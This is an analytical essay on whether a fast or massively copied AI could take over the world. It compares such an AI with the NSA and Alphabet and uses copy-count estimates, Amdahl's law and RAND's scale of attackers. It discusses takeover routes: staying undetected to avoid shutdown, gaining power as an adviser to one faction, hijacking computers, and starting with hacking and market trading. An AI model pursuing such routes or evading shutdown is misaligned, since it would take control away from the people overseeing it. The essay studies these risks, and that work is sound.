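# Could a fast or highly parallel AI take over the world? A comparison with intelligence agencies and large corporations

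## The argument and the terms it depends on

Some researchers think that an artificial intelligence (AI) that thinks much faster than people, or runs as a very large number of copies, could take control of the world. Others doubt it, often because they compare such an AI with existing institutions. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the American government, and companies such as Alphabet, the parent of Google, have more money, staff and engineering experience than a new AI would start with, yet none of them has taken over the world. The sceptics say an AI would have to do better than these institutions while running on chips and electricity that people supply and can cut off. The disagreement is about what an AI could do if it wanted power, and whether it would want power is a separate question.

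Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Narrow AI does one thing, such as playing chess or reading medical scans, often better than any person. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) complains that writers tend to use AGI and superintelligence interchangeably. The difference matters here because an AGI need only match ordinary human minds, whereas a superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014), greatly outperforms the best ones across many general fields. Showing that we will have AGI therefore doesn't show that it will outwit every government, and sceptics want to see the missing step.

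### Takeover and decisive strategic advantage

A takeover happens when an AI, or a group of AIs, gains control over the world's main decisions and people cannot reverse it. Holden Karnofsky means the same event when he writes of AI systems "disempowering humans entirely" in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. A takeover need not kill anybody, and a disaster caused by an AI is not always a takeover. An AI that blacks out a continent for a week has not taken over, because people can recover from the blackout, and neither has an AI that wrecks civilisation and its own power supply.

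Bostrom calls the means of takeover a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology or other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. The size of the lead needed depends on what everyone else can do. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since the winner may also have to be safe from later attacks.

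In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale finds Bostrom's definition too broad to test and narrows it. Under Pimpale's definition, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can, acting alone, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues developing, and if it could plausibly bring itself to do so. The second condition is the contentious one. A terrorist group might see a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few as a way to win, but a democracy could never use such a weapon and so would gain no advantage from it.

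Pimpale's definition complicates the comparison with institutions. If an agency had the means to dominate the world but would never use them, it would lack the advantage under this definition. The fact that it never took over would then be no evidence about what another actor could do with the same means.

An actor with a decisive advantage must also be able to prevent retaliation. Nuclear states deter one another because each expects the other to survive a first strike and hit back, so the actor would have to rule that out, for instance by disabling the enemy's missiles or killing the leaders who would give the order. Pimpale also separates capabilities that work in the open, such as a nuclear arsenal, from those that work only while they are secret, such as a drone swarm that an AI laboratory builds without anyone knowing. An AI that people could still switch off would mostly have to rely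 on secrecy, so much of the argument is about whether it would be detected.

In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano illustrated the size of lead involved using a project with a billion-dollar budget. If the project became a thousand times more productive, it would do the work of a trillion dollars, which Christiano noted would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. If it became ten thousand times more productive, it would do the work of ten trillion dollars, a modest fraction of world output. He also thought that a firm that grew that rich would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal everyone else's.

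Christiano allowed an exception for abrupt change. If the capacity to do AI research quickly grew from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Another commenter, diegocaleiro, objected that the whole economy is the wrong measure, because controlling the right small part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough to take over. That seems correct, but governments also guard their armies more closely than any other part of the economy.

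### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* summarises for the same reading group.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated brain that runs at ten thousand times the normal rate and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that rate equal about four and a half years of thinking at normal speed. The outside world does not speed up, so waiting a week for a laboratory culture to grow would feel like 190 years to such a mind.

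A *collective superintelligence* consists of many minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing human organisation. Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times the Earth's population and the same means of communication as ours. If one person in ten billion has Newton's talent, that planet has 700,000 such people alive at once. A collective superintelligence outperforms the NSA and Alphabet by definition, so applying the label to a large number of AI copies assumes that they would outperform these organisations, which is the point in dispute.

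A *quality superintelligence* can solve problems that no number of fast human minds could solve. The usual example is the gap between people and other animals. Chimpanzees would not produce algebra even if there were more of them or they thought faster.

Speed and numbers differ more than they seem to. Grace gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who works at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once finish only a little sooner than one. Adding people helps when they can work on different parts of a task at the same time, but they then spend some of their effort on communication. Grace concludes that a speed intelligence can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well.

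She also notes that organisations are slower than their own members. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react at once, but the company decided months or years earlier on the procedures that put the employee there. An AI with the breadth of a large organisation and the reaction time of one person would be new, and neither the organisation nor the person is a very good guide to it.

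More minds may also achieve less than the arithmetic about Newtons implies. PhilGoetz, a commenter under Grace's post, used four lists of significant advances to estimate output per scientist, and found that it fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much. Goetz argued that the scientific community is too poorly organised to absorb most of what its members produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had picked the easy discoveries. The counts don't show which explanation is right, and they may be unreliable, because people who compile lists of great advances may pick a similar number from each period. Still, on either explanation, a million extra researchers would achieve far less than a million times as much.

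Bostrom answers this with what he calls *indirect reach*. Each form of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others, so an AI that began with only speed could do the research that leads to quality superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, makes a related claim about technology in general, that AI could drive a century of progress in a few years by accelerating research. How far either claim holds depends on how much of the research is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments, such as growing a cell culture.

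### The four premises

With the terms fixed, the sceptical argument looks like this:

1. To take over the world, an AI would need at least the spying, hacking, money and engineering of the strongest existing institutions.
2. Those institutions have not taken over the world.
3. Speed and copies do not by themselves supply these abilities.
4. The AI depends on infrastructure that people run and can cut.

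The conclusion that an AI could not take over rests on premises 1 and 3. If the abilities are necessary and the AI has no way of getting them, the conclusion follows. The weak point is the phrase "by themselves". Through indirect reach, an AI might turn speed into abilities it lacked at the start. If so, premise 3 describes only the AI's starting position, and it supports only the claim that a takeover would be delayed. Pimpale reports reasons to expect a long delay: a new weapon may need a great deal of power and many physical experiments, may be hard to fit into existing forces, and may fail the first time it is used in the field.

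Premise 2 adds less than one might expect. It shows that abilities on the scale of the NSA's have not been enough so far, in the hands of people who answer to a government and may never have tried to rule the world. An AI that only matched the agency would therefore have no particular reason to expect success, but the premise does not show how much more ability it would need. *Narrow AI Nanny* proposes that the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower could use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and then use that advantage to watch everyone who might build something more dangerous. The proposal is not evidence that the plan would work, but it suggests that an agency might need only one more capability to dominate the world, and that its present position need not be the most it could achieve.

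Premise 4 supports only the claim that an AI could not take over quickly or unseen. People can stop an AI by cutting its power if they know that they should, agree to do it, and can manage without the work the AI was doing. Even then, the premise holds only until the AI is self-sufficient, meaning it could keep running and multiplying without people. Until that point, the AI has to either avoid being noticed or keep people willing to run it.

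The argument also depends on how fast AI develops. Early writers imagined a jump from human level to strong superintelligence within hours or weeks. Pimpale expects it to take months to years if progress continues along the lines of today's large language models, with several projects advancing together and none far ahead. This supports sceptics who think a takeover wouldn't happen quickly, but it gives much less support to those who think it would never happen, since an AI could still take over in plain view over ten years if nobody stopped it.

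### Kruel's early version

Alexander Kruel made an early form of this case around 2011 and 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. His target in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* was the argument for donating to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI. Kruel held that the argument needed a whole string of premises to be true together:

P(FOOM) = P(P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3 ∧ P4 ∧ P5)

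FOOM is slang for explosive self-improvement by an AI. The first three premises are that fast, dangerous self-improvement is logically possible, physically possible and economically feasible. P4 is that it is the default result of building AGI, and P5 is that people will develop AGI quickly. The probability that all the premises are true can't exceed that of the least probable one, and adding a premise can never raise it. This reasoning is sound, but it applies only to explosive self-improvement. An AI could gain power gradually, or receive it from people, without all five premises being true.

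Kruel made the dependence argument under the heading of economic feasibility. He observed that producing a modern smartphone takes a whole technological civilisation, including chip factories that cost a billion dollars, so an AI would need either the help of such a civilisation or control of advanced nanotechnology. He thought it would be hard for an AI to use money to get what it needed, because even a huge company that hides behind fake identities has to employ real people, learn from experience and wait for results. He also thought an AI could not create a new Intel or Apple over a few years without its creators noticing. He made a similar point with a thought experiment about modern scientists who travel back to fight the Roman empire. Kruel's examples are companies, and the comparison with the NSA extends the same reasoning to a state agency.

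He was equally doubtful that speed could make up the difference. He suggested that if the whole Babylonian world were sped up, some insights would obviously arrive sooner, but many depend on experiments that nobody can hurry. He also asked whether a chimpanzee's brain, running a million times faster, would soon reach human intelligence, which is very close to Bostrom's own illustration of quality. Both men treat speed and quality as different things, but they disagree about whether a human-level mind could use speed to gain quality.

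One part of Kruel's case has aged badly. To improve itself safely, he argued, an AI would have to understand its own workings, and its creators could then use the same understanding to see what it was planning. That suits the AI that many people expected at the time, which programmers would write out explicitly. Large language models acquire their behaviour in training, and engineers cannot read a model's plans off its code. Nor does an AI have to understand itself in order to train a successor, any more than its engineers do. (It might then be unable to guarantee that the successor shares its goals, which is some comfort to the sceptic.)

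The argument about Intel and Apple has held up better, although circumstances have changed. Companies are now spending billions on data centres for AI, so an AI would have to divert part of an existing industry rather than build its own in secret.

Kruel's demand for concrete detail also remains fair. Nintil's essay on AI risk, *Set Sail For Fail?*, reports that writers often assert a takeover without saying much about how it would happen, and instead point to self-replicating nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement or superhuman powers of persuasion.

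### The usual reply

People who take the danger seriously mostly answer that an AI need not copy these institutions, because it might be qualitatively better. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than ours, never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences. It adds that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough, since groups of people have repeatedly exploited fairly small leads in science, technology and planning. If so, premise 1 is false, because an AI could win on weapons design, say, with poor spying and little money. But the supplement claims only that such superiority may be enough, and its evidence is historical, so the argument depends on how those groups won.

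Institutions also have internal limits that an AI might escape. Staff leak secrets, quarrel and look after their own careers. Copies of a single AI could have the same goals from the start and, in some designs, share memories. Bostrom adds that rivals would find no disgruntled employees to bribe. On this view, the NSA's record reflects how hard it is to get thousands of people to conspire, so premise 2 has little bearing on AI. This reply assumes that copies would keep the same goals while working on different tasks with different information, which is uncertain. Identical copies would also share the same blind spots.

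People might also give an AI its power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of the *AI 2027* scenario, suggested in the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* that a takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI as strategic adviser to one of them. The people who could switch it off would then be its allies. This is probably the most serious problem for premise 4, because it requires no exotic technology, only an AI so useful that its allies would expect to lose without it.

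Nine cases, some historical and some about AI itself, bear on the premises in different ways.

| Case | Premise | What it can help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of AI copies | 3 | Whether numbers and speed add up to the abilities of a great institution |
| The NSA | 1 and 2 | What the strongest spying and hacking can achieve, and what limits it |
| Alphabet | 1 and 2 | How much control over the world money and engineering can buy |
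| The East India Company and the Spanish conquests | 1 | Whether a small force must match its opponents before it can rule them |
| The American nuclear monopoly | 2 | Why the sole owner of a superior weapon did not take over |
| AI agents in cyberattacks | 3 | How much hacking ability AI already supplies |
| AI on hijacked computers | 4 | Whether an AI could escape the machines that its owners control |
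| Chips, power and labour | 4 | How long an AI would go on needing people |
| The *AI 2027* scenario | 1 and 4 | Whether an AI could receive power that it could not seize |

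## Hundreds of millions of AI copies in a data centre

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument is that speed and copies do not by themselves give an AI the abilities of a great institution. The best-known challenge to this premise is a calculation Holden Karnofsky published on Cold Takes in 2022. Training an AI model takes vastly more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will already have the hardware to run, by Karnofsky's estimate, several hundred million copies.

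### Karnofsky's calculation

Karnofsky supposed that human-level AI arrives around 2036, as a single model that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. He took his inputs from the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing needs of such a model partly by comparison with the human brain. Training the model takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. If the developer spends the same number of operations on running copies, the sum is:

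10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds

10^16 seconds ÷ (3.15 × 10^7 seconds per year) ≈ 317 million years

That's one copy running for 317 million years, or 317 million copies running for one year. Karnofsky put that many copies at more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He treated this as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on each chip, so their population might reach billions.

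This estimate is old and both inputs are uncertain. Karnofsky assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, and that training would take about ten times the computing power Cotra's central estimate gave for what would be available in 2036. A tenfold error in either input changes the estimated number of copies tenfold.

The sum also leaves out how long training takes, which determines how many copies can run at once:

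copies at once = training operations ÷ (training time in seconds × operations per second per copy)

If training takes a year, the hardware used for it could run 317 million copies at once. But developers train their models faster than that. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, in 95 days, according to *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 review of such estimates. Hardware that performs 10^30 operations in 100 days could run about 1.2 billion copies at once, so Karnofsky's number is low on this point.

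*Counting AGIs* also describes an estimate by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, who applied the method to GPT-4. Davidson estimated that training took 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days, or about 3 × 10^18 per second. Producing one token (a piece of text about three quarters of a word long) took roughly 10^12 operations, so the same hardware could produce 3 million tokens per second. Counting ten tokens per second as one copy, Davidson got 300,000 copies. He expected the number to rise about tenfold with each generation of models. If developers make a model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much data, training takes a hundred times as much computation, but producing each token takes only ten times as much. The number of copies therefore grows with the square root of the computation used in training, which is why estimates for future models are so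 large.

Karnofsky doesn't think the copies would have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. He asks us to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. We would worry about them, he says, so we should worry about the AIs too. The analogy answers the objection that AIs have no bodies well. It is weaker on premise 4, because people on another planet have their own food and power and we couldn't switch them off. Karnofsky accepts that the threat of shutdown would hinder the AIs, but expects a large population to find a way round it.

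Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that copies of an AI researcher would need chips to train a better model as well as chips to run on. People who expect explosive growth often assume that a developer will train the AI on a large cluster and then fill the same cluster with millions of copies, which would leave no room for that training. The objection doesn't refute the arithmetic on the number of copies, but it does mean that the developer can't run all of them and train a fast-improving successor at the same time.

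### The same sum with 2026 figures

It's possible to redo the calculation for one developer or for all the world's AI chips. The one-developer version is closer to what Karnofsky did, and it needs these assumptions:

- The training run takes 9.7 × 10^26 operations. *Counting AGIs* gives this as the projected largest run for 2026, based on work by the research group Epoch AI.
- Training lasts 100 days.
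- Each token costs 100 to 600 billion operations. This is the estimate for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of 2025, in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*
- Each copy produces 103 tokens per second, the speed that Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives for Anthropic's strongest generally available model.
- The chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it.

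The hardware then performs about 1.1 × 10^20 operations per second and each copy needs between 1 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^13, so it can run roughly 2 to 11 million copies. The assumed chip speed is generous, since Epoch AI assumes that chips reach only 5 to 30% of their rated speed when running models. The projected training run may also be too large, and a run a tenth of the size would leave room for a tenth as many copies. A single developer could therefore run millions of copies at most, well short of Karnofsky's hundreds of millions.

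Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips worldwide could have produced at the end of 2025 while running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download. By its estimate, they could have produced 6 billion tokens per second with 25,000 tokens of text in the model's context, but only 500 million with 128,000, which is more like a long agent task.

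Capacity has grown since then. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The gap probably has to do with memory, because a model working on a long task spends most of its time reading data from the chip's memory. A new chip with faster memory therefore helps more than its raw computing power suggests.

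Multiplying the Blackwell figures by 4.6 gives a rough estimate for the end of 2026:

| Text in view | Tokens per second, end of 2025 | After 4.6-fold growth | Copies at 35 tokens per second | Copies at 103 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 27.6 billion | 790 million | 270 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 2.3 billion | 66 million | 22 million |

The slower speed is the minimum that Epoch AI assumes users will accept. The table's numbers also depend on four assumptions: growth continued at the same rate to the end of the year, every Blackwell chip only runs copies, a leading model takes no more computing power to run than Kimi, and faster copies don't reduce the total output. All four probably make the numbers too high. On the other hand, the table covers only Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end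 of 2025.

Karnofsky's figure of 317 million falls inside this range, ten years earlier than he expected. But nobody owns all of those chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

A more careful estimate gives a similar number. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started from projected shipments of the fast memory that AI chips need and calculated that the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the best models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, about as many as four full-time employees. Together, the agents would match 140 to 700 million employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents based on DeepSeek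 V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

### Copies and workers

An hour of an AI copy's work isn't necessarily equivalent to an hour of a person's. Epoch AI tried several ways of converting between the two for OpenAI's hardware in 2025, which it estimated produced about 19 trillion tokens per day. People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do a software task that takes a person an hour, so by that measure the output equals that of only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's gives about 100,000 workers.

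These methods give estimates that differ by a factor of 800 for the same chips. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. This uncertainty is much larger than a year's growth in chips. Karnofsky's calculation is also uncertain because he, too, had to guess how much computing power equals one person.

All of this applies only to tasks that the AI can do, because ten million copies that all fail at the same step of a job won't finish it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

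Karnofsky's population of AI copies grows by earning money, so a copy adds to it only if it earns more than its chips cost. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting took an average of 44.1 minutes and $26.54 per task, or about $36 per hour. At that price, running 100 million copies nonstop for a year would cost about $32 trillion, roughly a quarter of world output. A developer pays less than the list price for its own model and prices tend to fall, so this isn't a permanent barrier. But a population of that size would need a lot of very well-paid work.

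The chips also have other users. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold per year, while supply was growing only 3.4-fold. If that continues, nearly every chip will have a paying customer, who would notice if the copies stopped doing the customer's work. Li and Bye raise the opposite possibility, that the supply of chips could grow faster than demand and leave a glut of agents. A glut would suit a hostile AI better, since it could rent idle hardware cheaply without taking it from anyone.

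### A "country of geniuses"

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, starts from similar numbers but assumes much more capable AI. He describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone for days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies on the hardware that trained it, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

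Amodei then asks what a national security adviser should think if such a country appeared around 2027, with 50 million people who are all more capable than any living scientist or statesman and think ten times as fast as we do. He says the adviser should call it perhaps the most serious threat in a century. He thinks the country would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. The best counterargument he can find is that the geniuses have no bodies. He answers that they could take control of existing robots and design new ones, and that people already do many things for others they have never met.

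Amodei's country of 50 million is frightening because its people are faster than everyone else and better at everything. South Korea has about 50 million ordinary people and isn't close to ruling the world. Karnofsky's argument is more useful for testing premise 3 because he grants the sceptic that the copies are no more capable than humans. Amodei assumes they are superhuman from the start. Few sceptics would deny that 50 million such minds are dangerous, but they would say that no one has shown how to create them.

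### How fast a copy thinks

At 103 tokens per second, Claude Fable 5.2 produces text about 12 times as fast as a person thinks. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times quicker, which would make the model up to about 30 times as fast as a person. Both speeds fall within Amodei's range.

But models also use more words than people do. GPT-5 needed 100,000 tokens for the easier tasks that take a person an hour. At 103 tokens per second, a model would finish such a task in 16 minutes. If an hour-long task needed a million tokens, the model would take 2.7 hours, longer than the person. The newest models may use fewer tokens than GPT-5, though Fable 5.2 at its highest setting is among the slowest, wordiest and most capable of the models that Artificial Analysis compares it with. For now, developers are giving up much of the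 available speed to get better answers.

Running copies faster also means running fewer of them on the same chips. A chip works most efficiently when it serves many copies together, since it can load the model from memory once and use it for all of them. Serving fewer copies makes each one faster but wastes some of the chip's capacity. Anthropic's fast mode costs twice as much per token. If that price is proportional to the hardware used, a copy running at 2.5 times the speed takes up five times as much hardware, so a data centre running only fast mode would have a fifth as many copies and produce half as much text. Running as many copies as Karnofsky describes at the speeds Bostrom describes would take far more chips than either one alone.

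### Amdahl's law

Even with unlimited speed, a project can't finish before its slowest unavoidable part. Computer designers use a formula for this called Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument in 1967 about machines with many processors:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here *p* is the share of a project's time spent on work that can be sped up, *N* is how many times faster that work becomes, and *S* is how many times faster the whole project becomes.

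Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 80 spent thinking and 20 spent on physical waiting, such as growing cells or waiting for a part to arrive. Then *p* is 0.8. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the 80 weeks shrink to 8 and the project takes 28 weeks, so it is 3.6 times faster. If thinking becomes a hundred times faster, the project takes 20.8 weeks. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still take 20 weeks, so speeding up the thinking can't make it more than five times faster.

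The same formula shows why adding copies helps less than speeding them up. Suppose that half of the thinking has to happen in order, because each step depends on the one before. Unlimited copies at human speed can eliminate only the other 40 weeks of thinking, so the project still takes 60 weeks and is only 1.7 times faster. Copies that also think ten times faster finish the ordered part in 4 weeks and complete the project in 24.

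A limit of five only partly supports the sceptics, because a government that developed a new weapon in two years while its rivals needed ten would have a very large lead. The limit also rises if the waiting gets shorter. Once thinking is ten times faster, making it infinitely fast would save only another 8 weeks, while halving the waiting would save 10.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, made the general version of this objection in a 2008 essay called *Thinkism*, his name for the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly argues that scientific progress is limited mostly by a lack of evidence. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider. Similarly, a superintelligence couldn't work out how to stop ageing by reading everything biologists have written, because the data it would need don't exist yet. Someone has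 to run the experiments, and greater intelligence doesn't make cells and bodies change any faster.

One reply is that a better scientist needs fewer experiments, since many of the ones researchers run are badly designed or uninformative. If an AI needed only a quarter as many, the 20 weeks of waiting in the example would fall to 5, and the maximum speedup would rise from five times to twenty. This doesn't help when the wait is for a single long experiment. A trial testing whether a drug adds ten years to people's lives will take at least ten years, unless researchers find a reliable early sign.

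Simulation could replace some experiments. Kelly replied in a later essay that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and that only checking it against the world shows whether the omission matters. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is evidence for both views. It gives in minutes an answer that used to take a laboratory months or years. But it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over about fifty years, and biology has few other datasets like that.

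A laboratory can also run many experiments at once. Testing a thousand compounds together involves no more waiting than testing one. Many AI copies would help here, since each could plan and analyse its own experiment. But they would need a thousand sets of equipment, and people or robots to operate them, so reducing the wait means spending more on physical resources. Running experiments together doesn't help if the second depends on the result of the first.

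The most important reply is that some fields need hardly any physical work. In mathematics, *p* is close to 1. It is also high in software, although programmers have to wait for tests to run. AI research is less clear. *Counting AGIs* notes that a large training run can take months and that the time needed for experiments may slow progress further. If AI research consists mostly of waiting for chips, then Amdahl's law also limits how far an AI could use its speed to improve the quality of its thinking.

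Amodei partly agrees with Kelly. He says the response time of the physical world may limit his geniuses. In an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, which is about ten times faster. Under Amdahl's law, this is possible only if unavoidable waiting makes up no more than a tenth of the time biological research now takes. Kelly would presumably say it makes up much more, but neither of them has measured it.

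### Mathematics and the laboratory in 2026

AI has done about as well in mathematics as the replies to Kelly would predict. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces, and GeekRadar reports that a proof-checking program confirmed the main result. AI use has also spread well beyond famous problems. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that mathematicians acknowledged using AI in 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and credited it with a substantial research contribution in 6%. Some of that rise may be because mathematicians have become more willing to admit using AI.

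These results don't refute Kelly's objection, since mathematicians don't need to wait for cells to grow. But they do refute the weaker claim that fast thinking on its own achieves little. Human mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years.

The evidence from laboratories is weaker. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using a large language model, nearly as many as acknowledged using specialised tools such as AlphaFold. This shows that biologists are using AI, but not that their experiments finished any sooner.

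Kelly's view implies that they often wouldn't. Suppose that AI saves a biologist eight hours of reading and planning in a 40-hour week, and the biologist spends those hours thinking of more hypotheses. The new hypotheses lengthen the queue for the same equipment, and testing becomes the bottleneck. But AI could also shorten the queue by helping the biologist discard bad ideas early or analyse results faster. The speed of a laboratory designed for human researchers is also a poor guide to the speed of one where an AI chooses the experiments and robots run them all night.

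The difference between mathematics and biology would affect how an AI sought power. Developing a new weapon requires materials, a workshop and tests, which take time and which people might notice. Breaking into computers and trading on financial markets involve much less waiting, and an AI could do most of the work from inside the data centre. It would probably start with these methods, competing with intelligence agencies and large companies that already use them well.

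## The US National Security Agency

The National Security Agency is the usual benchmark for spying and hacking. It is part of the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). It intercepts communications, breaks into foreign computer networks and protects the US government's secrets. Most of what the public knows about its methods comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked in 2013, so many published details are more than ten years old.

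### Staff, money and access

The agency keeps the size of its staff secret, but press estimates from 2013 put it at about 40,000. Snowden also leaked that year's budget for the National Intelligence Program, which pays for most American spying. The NSA's share was $10.8 billion of the $52.6 billion total, as TheBlaze (2013) reported, and the CIA's was $14.7 billion.

Since then the government has published only totals. It requested $81.9 billion for the same programme for fiscal year 2027, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* adds $50.0 billion for military intelligence, up from the $30.9 billion for 2026 reported in Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal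 Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). If the NSA still receives about a fifth of the national programme, as it did in 2013, it would get about $17 billion.

That is a lot of money for an agency, but it would be very little for a world power, since both requests together come to about 0.1% of world output. An AI developer that can run millions of copies could also easily match the agency's headcount. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price of about $36 an hour, $17 billion would run about 54,000 copies around the clock for a year.

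An AI would find it harder to match the agency's access to networks. Snowden's documents describe American companies handing over messages under legal orders, and taps on the fibre-optic cables that carry internet traffic. They also describe staff who intercepted routers in the post, fitted them with implants (hidden software or hardware that lets an outsider control a device) and sent them on to the buyers. This access depends on American law, on the large share of the world's traffic that crosses American territory, and on decades of cooperation with allied agencies.

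The NSA also keeps a stock of zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. Nobody outside the agency knows how many it has. In 2015 the agency said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review to the makers, but it didn't say how long it had used them first. The leaked budget included $25.1 million for buying more flaws from private sellers.

One detail in the leaked documents counts against premise 3, that speed and copies don't by themselves supply an institution's abilities. Barton Gellman and Ellen Nakashima of the *Washington Post* found that the agency's main hacking project had active implants in 68,975 machines in 2011, but made full use of only 8,448, about one in eight. The project's 1,870 staff were too few to work through what the implants could reach. An AI with many copies would not have had this labour shortage. However, the agency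 had already got into those machines and lacked only the labour to exploit them.

### RAND's scale of attackers

"NSA-level" can mean several things, but a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2024 makes the term more precise. RAND designed the scale to help AI companies judge who might steal their models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to the theft of research secrets. Each level of the scale describes the resources behind one operation.

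| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One, with some expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for an opportunity | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state, ordinary operation | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
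| 5 | Strongest states, top-priority operation | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

RAND estimates that the strongest states can each run more than a hundred level 4 operations a year, but only a handful at level 5. This roughly fits leaked records that American agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. A single billion-dollar operation would have used almost a tenth of the NSA's 2013 budget. So the agency works at level 5 against a few targets and at level 4 or lower against the rest.

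Besides people, time and money, a level 5 attacker by definition has infrastructure and access built up over decades, legal protection, and the power to intercept communications. A thousand expert AI copies with a billion dollars would have none of these at first. RAND points out that a state that already has them pays much less for its next attack than a newcomer would.

To see how much the extra resources help, RAND asked experts to score 38 methods of theft from 1 to 5 for each level of attacker, based on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an ordinary technology company. A supply of zero-days scored 1 for amateurs and 5 for attackers at level 5, the top level. Getting into computers with no network connection scored 2 at level 4 and 4 at level 5. Taking over the site with soldiers scored only 2 even at level 5, partly because the scores include whether an attacker would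 accept the risk.

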